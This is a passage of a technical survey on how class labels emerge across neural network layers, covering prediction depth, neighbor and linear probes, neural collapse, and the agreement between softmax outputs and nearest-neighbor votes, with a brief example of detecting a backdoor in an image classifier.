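An image of a bird against a blue sky, if held out of training, gets the label "airplane" in an early layer and keeps it. If the image is in the training set, the network is trained to output "bird", but the image's nearest neighbors are airplanes until the late layers. Likewise, in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomized, the neighbors of mislabeled images came from the images' original class at first and matched the random label only in later layers.

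This makes depth risky for cleaning datasets. Removing images with a high training depth would catch mislabeled pictures, but it would also discard members of rare subgroups and correctly labeled birds that resemble airplanes. Baldock and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem, since a network needs examples of rare groups to learn to classify them.

Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to the extreme of the third kind, "ambiguous unless the label is given", and replaced ResNet-18's final answer with the neighbor vote at layer 4. Accuracy on these images rose from 25% to 98%.

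Choosing the images this way largely guarantees the improvement. A low training depth means the votes match the recorded label from an early layer onward. A high depth when held out means the final answer contradicts at least one vote in a late layer. Images that are extreme on both measures therefore mostly have correct early votes and a wrong final answer.

The criterion also can't be applied to a new image, because measuring its training depth requires its true label and networks trained on it. Using the layer-4 vote for every image instead would lower accuracy on the "ambiguous" images, because their early votes are rarely right and the later layers recover the correct label for a sizable share of them. Even a perfect way of finding the 100 images would raise accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points, since it would correct 73 of 50,000 training images.

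### Networks that are right early and wrong late

Ostriches are one case where a network loses a correct label before its output. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) measured how common this is without using neighbor votes. They attached six small classifiers to a trained network, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. They trained only these classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same. They tested four convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

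On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 classified 59% of the test images correctly. For another 16%, the final answer was wrong but at least one of the six internal classifiers was right. These images made up 39% of the network's errors. The highest such share for any network and dataset was about 50%.

The sum of the two figures, 75%, is an upper bound that no practical system would reach. It counts an image as correct if any of seven answers is right, but a user wouldn't know which answer to choose. Several different guesses are also more likely than one to include the right label, even if the internal classifiers add no real information about the image.

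Kaya and colleagues tested a practical rule that stops at the first internal classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold. At its best setting, this raised the accuracy of the unchanged VGG-16 from 58.6% to 60.4%, a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 16. The main obstacle is that correct internal predictions have an average confidence of only about 0.3 on images where the final answer is wrong, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. Training the whole network together with its internal classifiers raised accuracy further, to 63.4%, but that produces a different network.

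Disagreement between layers was a better warning of errors than softmax confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured this disagreement for each image by summing the differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier. Only 5.5% of the misclassified images had less disagreement than the average correct prediction, while 24% had higher softmax confidence than the average correct prediction.

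### The share of same-label neighbors in larger networks

To follow a whole dataset through a network, researchers can compute the average share of an example's neighbors that have the same label as the example:

$$\chi^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k^l(i)} \mathbb{1}\{y_j = y_i\}$$

Here $N_k^l(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of example $i$ at layer $l$. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) computed the average share of these neighbors that have the same label as $i$. They used ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, with 90,000 ImageNet training images from 300 classes and $k=30$. Random neighbors would give a share of about 0.003. The share was only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 within the last ten or so layers. Other ResNet and VGG networks showed the same late jump. The networks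 had trained on these images, so the shares for new images would probably be lower.

Earlier layers can sort images usefully even when few of an image's neighbors share its label. By layer 97, the images had already separated into two large groups, mostly animals in one and man-made objects in the other. The groups split into individual classes only after layer 142, often by way of intermediate groups such as insects, birds or ships. Recording only the layer at which "wolf spider" wins the vote would miss this earlier sorting.

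How abruptly the share rises also depends on the dataset. In a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits, the share was already 0.78 for raw pixels and reached 1 by layer 34. On CIFAR-10 it rose more smoothly than on ImageNet. Most labels in an ImageNet classifier would therefore settle within a few layers, so prediction depth probably separates images less finely there than it did in Baldock and colleagues' experiments.

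Votes in the middle of such a network can also depend very little on the input, because the same few training images are among the nearest neighbors of most inputs. At layer 34, one training image was among the 30 nearest neighbors of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The most frequent neighbors were mostly simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

In models trained without class labels, the share of neighbors from the same class can rise and then fall. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied Image GPT, which learns to predict the next pixel of a picture. For ImageNet classes, the share peaked about 40% of the way through the network, at 0.15 for a model with 76 million weights, 0.27 for one with 455 million and 0.35 for one with 1.4 billion. It then declined toward the output.

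The drop was even clearer in protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The labels were groups of proteins with a common ancestor, and the share fell from about 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the decline to the training task, because the last layers have to reconstruct the details of the input. A neighbor-based classifier for such a model should therefore use representations from the middle layers. The phrase "the layer where the label settles" also has no clear meaning if the label becomes harder to read in later layers.

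A text given to a language model can have several labels. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They clustered the representations of each prompt's last token and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects and the answer letters, where 0 means no match beyond chance and 1 means a perfect match.

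Doimo and colleagues found that, with five example questions in the prompt, the clusters in Llama 3 8B's representations matched the questions' subjects best near the start of the network, with a score of 0.82. Clusters matched the answer letters only in the second half, and mainly after fine-tuning, when the score reached about 0.25. With examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the answer score stayed below 0.05, although the models had been fine-tuned to reach about the same accuracy. The model can therefore answer about as well without its representations forming groups by answer. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the scores were closer, at about 0.45 with fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with examples.

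Researchers are now applying neighborhood measures to individual words. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) examines how the neighborhoods of nouns, function words and other word classes reorganize across the layers of four language models, the largest with about 3 billion weights.

### A visual tool for inspecting traces

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) builds prediction depth into an interactive tool called DifficultyEyes. For each image, the tool compares the share of its neighbors in pixel space that have a different label, its prediction depth, and how often people disagree with its recorded label. The last measure uses a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about 50 human labels per image.

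A user can select, for example, all images that are easy by every measure but misclassified by the network, and then look at the labels, distances and pictures of their neighbors at each layer. Meng and colleagues tried this on a VGG-16 with 89.93% accuracy. The images they found included a truck without a cabin, which settled on "ship" very early, a ship with a red stripe, and a ship with a green deck on green water. They suggest that the network associates red patterns with trucks and green ones with frogs.

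Meng and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses that need further tests. The neighbors show which training images the ship with the red stripe resembles, but not whether the stripe is the reason. A user could check by recoloring the stripe and classifying the image again. Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool helps people find real problems faster than a plain list of errors.

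### Early settling and shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that appears with a label in the training data but doesn't define it, such as a blue sky for airplanes. Many shortcuts are simple colors or backgrounds, which early layers can pick up, so a prediction that relies on one might settle early. The birds that look like airplanes fit this pattern. Meng and colleagues' table of cases lists reliance on shortcuts as a possible cause when a network misclassifies an image that is easy by every measure.

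Early settling alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because typical images of a class also settle early. Garden birds and birds against the sky both have low depth when held out, but only the second group is misclassified. When a shortcut gives the right answer, as a blue sky does for most airplanes, the trace looks the same as an easy image's.

A shortcut can also take effect late. Kaya and colleagues examined a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a flaw that an attacker plants during training. The network labeled 98% of images with a small white square in the bottom right corner as "dog". On these images, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final layer 12%. Although the square is a very simple feature, most of the wrong answers appeared in the last quarter of the network.

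The trace was useful here because it showed that the answer changed late. Stopping early when an internal classifier was confident restored accuracy on these images to 84%. Looking for shortcuts only among labels that settle in early layers would have missed this one.

### Readable labels and used labels

A vote shows that examples with the same label lie close together at a layer, but not that the layer brought them together. In the digit dataset, 78% of an image's neighbors in raw pixel space already had its label. In a ResNet, a label can also remain readable at later layers just because each block adds its output to its input, which keeps the earlier numbers in the sum.

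Even if the votes at a layer are mixed, the label may still be present in a form that distance doesn't reveal. Distance weights every direction in the representation equally, whereas the next layer can weight a few directions heavily and ignore the rest. For instance, the language models that answered from examples in the prompt did so even though their representations hardly grouped by answer.

Being able to read a label from a layer does not prove that later layers use it. For the ostriches, the early votes were right but the final answer was usually something else, so the later layers did not simply pass on the neighbors' label.

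To find out whether later layers depend on what the vote measures, a researcher would have to change it. In the frog and bird example, they could alter the photograph's representation at layer 2 so that its neighbors become frogs, run the remaining layers and check whether the network still predicts "bird". If it does, layers 3 and 4 were relying on something else. The tracing studies of Baldock, Kaya, Doimo and their colleagues record representations but do not edit them in this way.

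## Neighbor probes and linear probes

Prediction depth is the layer where a label settles according to a neighbor vote, but a different test can give a different layer. Baldock and colleagues use a neighbor probe, a nearest-neighbor classifier applied to one layer's representations. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the same representations with the network's weights fixed. On some recent image models, the accuracies of the two probes differ by nearly 30 percentage points.

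### What each probe assumes

A linear probe has the same form as a softmax head, but a researcher can attach it to any layer. Logistic regression fits its weights to labeled examples. The boundary between two classes is always flat, a straight line for representations with two numbers and a plane for those with three. The probe works if some weighted sum of the numbers in a representation separates the classes, and it can give unhelpful numbers a weight near zero.

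A neighbor probe works if examples of a class lie close to others of that class, whatever shape the class has as a whole. Unlike a linear probe, it fits no weights, so it can't learn to ignore irrelevant dimensions. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) applies both probes to the same network, using logistic regression to assess linear separability and neighbors to assess local geometry.

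### A class that surrounds another

Suppose each representation consists of two numbers. Class A fills a disk of radius 1 around the origin, and class B forms a ring of radius 3 around it. With 1,000 examples of each class, adjacent points on the ring are about 0.02 apart on average, while every point of class A is at least 2 away. An input's nearest neighbors therefore all belong to its own class, so the neighbor probe is always right.

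The best straight line runs along the edge of the disk, with all of class A on one side and about 39% of the ring on the other. It classifies only about 70% of the examples correctly.

A linear probe would succeed if the representation also included the squared distance from the origin, which is at most 1 for class A and always 9 for class B. A later layer can compute this distance, so a jump in a linear probe's accuracy from one layer to the next may mean that the network has rearranged information it already had. Nonlinear probes can detect such information in earlier layers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that probing language models for sentence structure requires quadratic geometry, as the ring does.

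### A label among irrelevant numbers

Now suppose that a representation has 101 numbers. The first is +1 for class A and −1 for class B. The other 100 are unrelated to the class, and each varies independently around 0 with a normal distribution of variance 1. The squared distance between two examples $a$ and $b$ is:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = (a_0-b_0)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{100}(a_i-b_i)^2$$

The first term is 0 if the classes match and 4 if they differ. Each of the other terms averages 2, so their sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. The difference of 4 between classes is small next to this variation, so for a typical input, a random stored example of its own class is closer than one of the other class only about 55% of the time.

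With 1,000 stored examples, the label of the nearest one is right about two-thirds of the time. A vote among the 30 nearest averages out some of the noise and is right about 88% of the time. A linear probe fitted to the same examples puts nearly all its weight on the first number and is almost always right.

More irrelevant numbers widen the gap. With 1,000 of them and 10,000 examples, the linear probe is still almost always right, but the vote of 30 neighbors is right only about 68% of the time.

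### Separating a training set after one convolution

In Baldock and colleagues' VGG-16, a linear probe could separate all the CIFAR-10 training images by class after the first convolution, but neighbor accuracy stayed lower until the classes had clustered completely. If prediction depth used linear probes fitted to the whole training set, it would be the first layer for nearly every training image and would not distinguish easy images from hard ones.

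The early separation is weak evidence that the first layer has learned much about the classes. That layer outputs 65,536 numbers per image, and the training set has 50,000 images. When each image has more numbers than there are images, a linear boundary can usually separate the images under any labels, including random ones.

Baldock and colleagues therefore also fitted logistic regression to a random half of the images and measured its accuracy on the other half. This controls for memorization by the probe, but not by the network. If the network trained on both halves, its later layers have moved all the images toward their recorded labels, so the probe would probably do worse on images the network hasn't seen.

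### Control tasks and random labels

Linear probes became a standard diagnostic tool after Alain and Bengio attached them to convolutional networks in 2017, each trained for a single task, and found that accuracy rose with depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used more than 144,000 linear probes in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* and found that the last layer is often not the best one to probe in models trained for general use.

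A high score can also come from the probe itself. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that linear probes can score well on random labels because representations have so many dimensions. Probe results also depend on choices such as regularization and when to stop fitting.

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in 2019 with control tasks. In the version that *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses, every distinct word form gets a random label, so "bank" might always be class 3. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

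$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 92% accuracy and scores 80% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 90% and 30%. The simpler probe's selectivity (the difference between its two scores) is 60 points, compared with 12 for the first probe, so its result is better evidence about the representation.

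Neighbor probes also need this control because they store every example, even though they fit no parameters. The nearest neighbors of one occurrence of "bank" are likely to be other occurrences of "bank", which all have the same random label and would vote for it.

Shuffling the labels one example at a time is a different test, because it leaves no rule connecting a word to its label. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) did this for probes of a language model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per layer. Accuracy on held-out examples was 48.75%, close to chance, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. The paper also trained a classifier on only the words of the prompts, which helps show how much of a probe's score the wording could explain.

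In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) trained a Wide-ResNet, a large convolutional network, on either true or random labels, then applied a neighbor probe with $k=30$ and two linear classifiers to each layer. With true labels, accuracy improved gradually through the layers, and all three probes did equally well on new images at the layer before the output. With random labels, the probes could recover the training labels only in the last layers. The equal scores for true labels are unsurprising, since training a softmax head pushes each class into a compact group that both kinds of probe can find.

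### Paired scores for recent image models

Models trained without labels have no softmax head that pushes classes apart, so neighbor and linear probes can differ more in accuracy. Two recent papers report both scores for such models on ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns mainly by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image. It compares sources of training images using one model per source, each trained for a fifth of the full schedule. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained smaller DINOv3 models and masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

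| Paper | Model or training images | Neighbor probe | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DINOv3* | Unfiltered web images | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 |
| *DINOv3* | Images chosen for balanced coverage | 79.4 | 85.4 | 6.0 |
| *DINOv3* | Images similar to chosen datasets | 84.0 | 86.7 | 2.7 |
| *DINOv3* | Mixture of sources | 84.6 | 87.2 | 2.6 |
| *Growing to See* | MAE, ViT-L | 31.40 | 60.28 | 28.9 |
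| *Growing to See* | MAE, ViT-H (larger) | 36.59 | 66.25 | 29.7 |
| *Growing to See* | DINOv3, ViT-L | 82.17 | 83.40 | 1.2 |

The gap is far larger for the masked autoencoders than for the DINOv3 models, probably because reconstructing a picture requires details of color, texture and position that have little to do with its class. These details add to the distance between two photographs of the same animal, as the 100 irrelevant numbers did, but a linear probe can learn to give them little weight.

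The probes in *Growing to See* also use different inputs. The neighbor probe uses only the class token, a vector the network computes to summarize the image, while the linear probe also uses the average of the image's patch vectors. An MAE's training loss applies only to patches, so part of its gap may come from a class token that summarizes the image poorly.

The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of two training sets. In *DINOv3*, training on unfiltered images beat training on the balanced selection by 0.7 points on the neighbor probe but lost by 0.6 on the linear probe. The balanced selection also did much better at recognizing plant and animal species (81.3 against 70.1), so in this case the linear probe's ranking matched the result on another dataset.

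Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained networks that start shallow and gain layers during training. For the larger MAE, one way of adding layers raised linear accuracy from 66.25% to 68.05% but lowered neighbor accuracy from 36.59% to 34.60%. When they repeated the linear probe fitting three times, the results varied by only about 0.1 points. This doesn't include variation between training runs of the network, so the changes in accuracy may be partly due to chance.

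### Probes of language models

Research on language models relies mainly on linear probes, and direct comparisons with neighbor probes are less common. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) compares the two on a language model's attention values, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. The neighbor probe could distinguish tasks with different amounts of redundant information, but its scores stayed fairly low, and the paper prefers the linear probe. According to the paper, the information is concentrated in the first few words, so a probe has to weight the attention values unequally, which plain distance can't do.

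Some labels may depend on very few directions in a language model's representations. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, classifiers that used a single direction performed nearly as well as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. If the other directions vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, as in the noisy-coordinate case, a neighbor vote on the same layer could be much less accurate than the probe.

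Comparing a linear probe with a small neural network tests for the opposite problem, a label with a curved boundary. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) made this comparison for the truthfulness of answers, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and four datasets. The two probes' accuracy curves across the layers were nearly identical in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so truthfulness in these models is unlikely to resemble the ring, at least on those datasets.

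### Dominant dimensions and universal neighbors

The large dimensions that can dominate a distance sometimes carry little information. While the full-size DINOv3 model was training, a few dimensions grew to extreme values that were similar for all images. Removing these dimensions from the finished model barely changed its performance.

Suppose every vector has the value 100 in one dimension and its other values form a vector of length 10. Two images whose other values point in opposite directions still have a cosine similarity $s$ of 0.98. With the vote weight $\exp(s/0.07)$ that some image models use, an identical image would count only 1.3 times as much as the opposite one, so the vote is nearly unweighted. If the large value also varies between images, it can change which neighbors are nearest.

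*DINOv3* recommends applying the model's final normalization step to the last layer's output, because that step has learned to shrink the extreme dimensions. On earlier layers, it made results worse on some tasks, and standard rescaling worked better. Any method that takes neighbor votes from several layers of such a model should therefore rescale each layer separately. A linear probe can compensate for large dimensions through its weights, but rescaling makes the probe easier to fit. Odonnat and colleagues standardize the representations of their image models before fitting the probes.

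Some stored examples are close to nearly every input, as happened in the middle of the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The case with 100 irrelevant numbers shows one way this can happen. Leaving out the label coordinate, an input and a stored example each have a squared length of about 100, and the squared distance between them is, on average, the sum of the two. Among 1,000 stored examples, the one closest to the origin has a squared length of only about 62, so its squared distance to a typical input is about 38 less than an average example's. That gap is nearly ten times the class difference of 4, so the example votes for its own label for nearly every input.

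Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this advantage if the data are centered on the origin. Otherwise, examples that point in the average direction can still be close to most inputs, so it helps to subtract the mean first. Linear probes don't have this problem because they don't compare an input with individual stored examples.

### Matching the probe to the question

A linear probe tests whether a label can be predicted from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, the same kind of calculation that begins most layers. It is the better test of whether a softmax head could use the layer's representation. A neighbor probe tests whether the closest training examples share the label, which matters for DkNN, DWAC or any system that shows those examples to a user.

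A layer with a high linear score and a low neighbor score therefore contains information about the label but is a poor place to look for supporting examples. Advice about which layer to use for a linear probe may also not apply to neighbor votes. Odonnat and colleagues found that probing the activations inside a block of an image model worked best for 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, while probing the block's ordinary output worked best for 5.9%. Those activations usually contain more numbers than the output, which gives a linear probe more weights to fit but may only add noise to a distance. Anyone building a neighbor-based classifier would need to repeat the comparison with neighbor votes.

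## When the neighbor vote and the softmax agree or disagree

Many systems classify with the softmax head and show the user the nearest training examples as supporting evidence. Those examples support the decision only if their vote gives the same label for that input. The softmax and the neighbor vote can have similar test accuracy and still disagree on individual inputs.

### Equal accuracy and agreement on each input

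Suppose two classifiers each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly. If they mislabel the same ten in the same way, they agree on all 100. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20. In general, the rate at which two classifiers disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum.

By this rule, Papernot and McDaniel's accuracy figures imply that softmax and DkNN disagree on between 0.1% and 1.7% of MNIST digits, but on between 0.3% and 18.5% of SVHN house numbers. Wallace and colleagues' accuracies of 81.2% and 81.0% allow disagreement on up to 37.8% of sentence pairs. Accuracy figures therefore guarantee close agreement only when both classifiers are nearly always right.

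If the softmax head predicts "cat" but most of the neighbors are dogs, the neighbors favor a different label from the one the system chose, and showing only the cats among them would hide the conflict. A deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) avoids this conflict because its prediction is the weighted vote of the training examples, although a short list of those examples can still favor another label.

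### Networks trained on true and random labels

Cohen and colleagues measured agreement input by input. They trained three networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: the Wide-ResNet, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 640 units. On the representation just before the softmax head, they compared each network with a vote of the 30 nearest training images, with logistic regression and with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. For each of these models $M$, they computed the share of test images on which it predicts the same label as the network:

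$$P_{\text{SAME}}(M) = P\left(f_M(x) = f_{\text{DNN}}(x)\right)$$

All three models matched the networks' test accuracy. The neighbor vote agreed with the network more often as training progressed and in deeper networks, with agreement close to 100% for the deepest. Such high agreement is nearly inevitable on MNIST, since both classifiers are almost always right. It is more informative on CIFAR-100, where the vote must also repeat most of the network's mistakes.

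Cohen and colleagues also compared probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of neighbors with label $i$ and $q_i$ is the softmax probability of that label, then:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If 27 of 30 neighbors are cats and 3 are dogs, and the softmax head gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, the divergence is 0.23.

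When the Wide-ResNet trained on true labels, the divergence followed the same course on training and test images. With random labels, the two curves stayed together until the network first classified every training image correctly. After that, the divergence fell toward zero on training images but rose and then leveled off on test images. The linear models showed this split less consistently. Cohen and colleagues also produced a milder split with true labels by forcing the network to overfit. They used only part of the training set and removed data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small).

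"DNN or k-NN: That is the Generalize vs. Memorize Question" concludes that a network behaves like a neighbor classifier on new data only when it generalizes. Its layer-by-layer probes showed that memorization happens only in the last layers.

The evidence from random labels is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the divergence can rise while the labels still agree. If all 30 neighbors are cats and the softmax head gives cat the highest probability, but only 0.4, the divergence is 0.92. The result doesn't show how often the network and the vote chose different labels. Still, a developer could compute the divergence on new images without labeling them and look for a gap from the training set.

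*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) compares the same two distributions for a small CIFAR-10 network and describes them as very close, with a median chi-square distance of 0.143. However, for each image it uses whichever $k$ from 10 to 300 gives the closest match. A working system has to fix $k$ in advance, so its match would be worse.

### Networks that memorize differently

Gu and Tresp (2019) argue in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* that networks and neighbor classifiers differ in kind. The stored examples, distance measure and $k$ fully determine a neighbor classifier. Gu and Tresp asked whether the training data determine a network in the same way.

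Gu and Tresp trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with random labels. In each group, two networks had the same design but different starting weights, and the other two had different designs. Using an image generator trained on the same pictures, they searched for the images that most strongly activated each output class of one network. They then gave these images to the other networks and measured how far the outputs diverged. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, while those trained on random labels responded very differently, even when only the starting weights differed. Gu and Tresp conclude that networks all learn in the same way but can memorize in many different ways.

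This result is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' findings. Gu and Tresp compare networks with one another, not with a neighbor vote, and they use images built to be extreme. Cohen and colleagues take the neighbor vote in the network's own representation, which also changes from one training run to the next, so two networks can disagree with each other while each agrees with its own neighbors. Gu and Tresp do show that the training images and labels alone do not determine what a memorizing network predicts, so a list of its nearest examples leaves out the effect of the training run.

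### Neural collapse

High agreement in the last layer has a geometric explanation. A network can classify every training image correctly while its loss is still above zero, because the probability of the right label is still below 1. Training usually continues past that point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in 480 networks, covering three families of convolutional design and seven image datasets. They found four changes in the representation just before the softmax head, which they call neural collapse:

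1. The training examples of each class gather at their class mean.
2. The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and equally far apart in angle. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle. With $C$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes.
3. The softmax weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

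The last property follows from the others. Let $h$ be an input's representation, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the overall mean. Once the weights line up with the means, the class with the highest softmax score is the one with the largest product $(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G)$. The squared distance to a class mean is:

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2$$

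The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because the class means have equal length, so the class with the largest product also has the smallest distance. Papyan and colleagues also checked this on test images and found that the share on which the network's choice differed from the class with the nearest training mean fell toward zero as training continued.

### Agreement that collapse guarantees

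Under complete collapse, all training examples of a class have the same representation. The $k$ nearest training examples to any new input then all belong to the class with the nearest mean, provided that class has at least $k$ examples. The vote is unanimous and always matches the softmax head.

In a collapsed network, the neighbor vote matches the softmax label for any input, including misclassified and out-of-distribution ones. For example, if a collapsed digit classifier labels the letter B as an 8, all 75 of the B's nearest neighbors would be eights, and the unanimous vote would add no information to the softmax label. This may explain part of the near-perfect agreement that Cohen and colleagues found in their deepest networks.

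Earlier layers offer a better test because collapse reaches them later, if at all. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) tracked collapse in a network with three hidden layers as it trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that a neighbor vote taken several layers before the output is less certain to match the softmax.

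Collapse on the training set also does not make a network accurate. Hui and colleagues point out that a network could collapse perfectly on its training images and still behave like a random function on new ones. The neighbor vote and the softmax would then agree on random answers. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that approximate collapse and a small test error occur together when a linear boundary separates the classes well, but classes in real data may not be so well separated.

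### Where collapse is incomplete

Hui and colleagues measured the ratio of variation within classes to variation between classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio fell close to zero on the training images but not on the test images. Test variation did not become negligible for any combination of network and dataset they tried. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test variation fell, but training variation at the end of training rose.

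New images therefore fall between the class means as well as on them. If the training classes have collapsed only partly, the vote and the softmax head can disagree. Suppose the representation is a single number. The training examples of class A lie between −1 and 1, with mean 0, and those of class B lie between 6 and 14, with mean 10. A new input at 4 is 4 away from the mean of A and 6 away from the mean of B, so a nearest-mean rule predicts A. But the closest A example is 3 away and the closest B example is only 2 away, so the nearest few neighbors vote for B.

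Whether a network collapses depends on how it is trained. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training algorithms in more than 3,900 runs on small image datasets. Networks trained with SGD or Adam collapsed, but networks trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of through the gradient, did not. In one Fashion MNIST comparison, the mismatch between softmax weights and class means was 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. AdamW still reduced within-class variation by 97% from its starting value. Its classes therefore form tight groups, which favors a clear neighbor vote, but the softmax boundary need not lie halfway between them.

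Ordinary training may also stop too early for neural collapse to occur. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps, either in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets or in the language model BERT-Base on two text datasets. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) adds that the nearest-mean result assumes all classes are equally common.

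Language models that predict the next word are further from meeting these conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) includes among them that inputs with nearly identical representations belong to the same class and that training continues past zero error. Next-word prediction breaks the first condition because the same opening words can continue in many ways. It breaks the second because this ambiguity keeps training error above zero.

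A developer can judge how informative last-layer agreement is for a given classifier by measuring the spread within each training class at that layer. Agreement is weak evidence if the spread is close to zero, and otherwise carries some information because the vote and the softmax could have disagreed.

### Disagreement as a warning

When the vote and the softmax head are equally accurate, the softmax head is wrong on at least half of the inputs where they disagree. This is because each is right on the same number of those inputs, and both are wrong on the rest.

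Disagreement is a strong warning, but checking for it can miss most errors. Suppose both methods are 90% accurate on a task with two classes and disagree on 4% of inputs. The softmax head is wrong on half of those, or 2% of all inputs. It is also wrong on another 8% of all inputs, where the two methods agree, so a check for disagreement catches only one in five of its errors. The check can catch fewer errors as agreement approaches 100%.

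The trust score turns this check into a graded measure. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first remove a fraction $\alpha$ of each class's training examples, namely those in the sparsest regions. With 1,000 cats and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are the 100 cats whose tenth-nearest fellow cat is farthest away. This keeps a single odd or mislabeled example from setting the distance to a class. If $H_c$ is what remains of class $c$, $h(x)$ is the classifier's prediction and $\tilde{h}(x)$ is the nearest other class, the score is:

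$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{d(x, H_{\tilde{h}(x)})}{d(x, H_{h(x)})}$$

Suppose the nearest cat is at distance 2, the nearest dog at 3 and the nearest fox at 5. If the classifier predicts cat, the score is 3/2 = 1.5. If it predicts dog, the score is 2/3 = 0.67. A score below 1 means the nearest remaining example does not have the predicted label. Because the score is a ratio, distances of 200 and 300 also give 1.5, so the score does not detect inputs that are far from every example.

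Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. Even the best classifier errs on ambiguous inputs, so a low score suggests that a prediction is unreasonable, but not necessarily wrong.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" sorts test inputs by trust score and measures how many of the lowest-scoring ones the classifier got wrong. On five small standard datasets, with a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression, ranking by trust score identified errors more precisely than ranking by the classifier's own confidence. The advantage shrank as a digit-classification network became more accurate with training.

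On larger image datasets there was little or no advantage. The networks were 99.07% accurate on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN and 93.56% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the result was essentially negative even though accuracy was only 70.48%, which left many errors that a useful score could have caught, so high accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. The number of dimensions cannot fully explain the result either, because reducing the representations to 20 dimensions made little difference. All the representations tested came from the last layers, where training has already arranged the examples to suit the softmax head, so the distances may mostly repeat the information in the softmax confidence.

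*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) estimates whether to trust a prediction by combining the softmax probabilities with the input's similarities to its nearest training examples in each class. With ten neighbors in each of ten classes, the estimate uses 100 similarities and ten probabilities. It therefore uses distances to every class, whereas the trust score uses only two distances.

### Combining the two outputs

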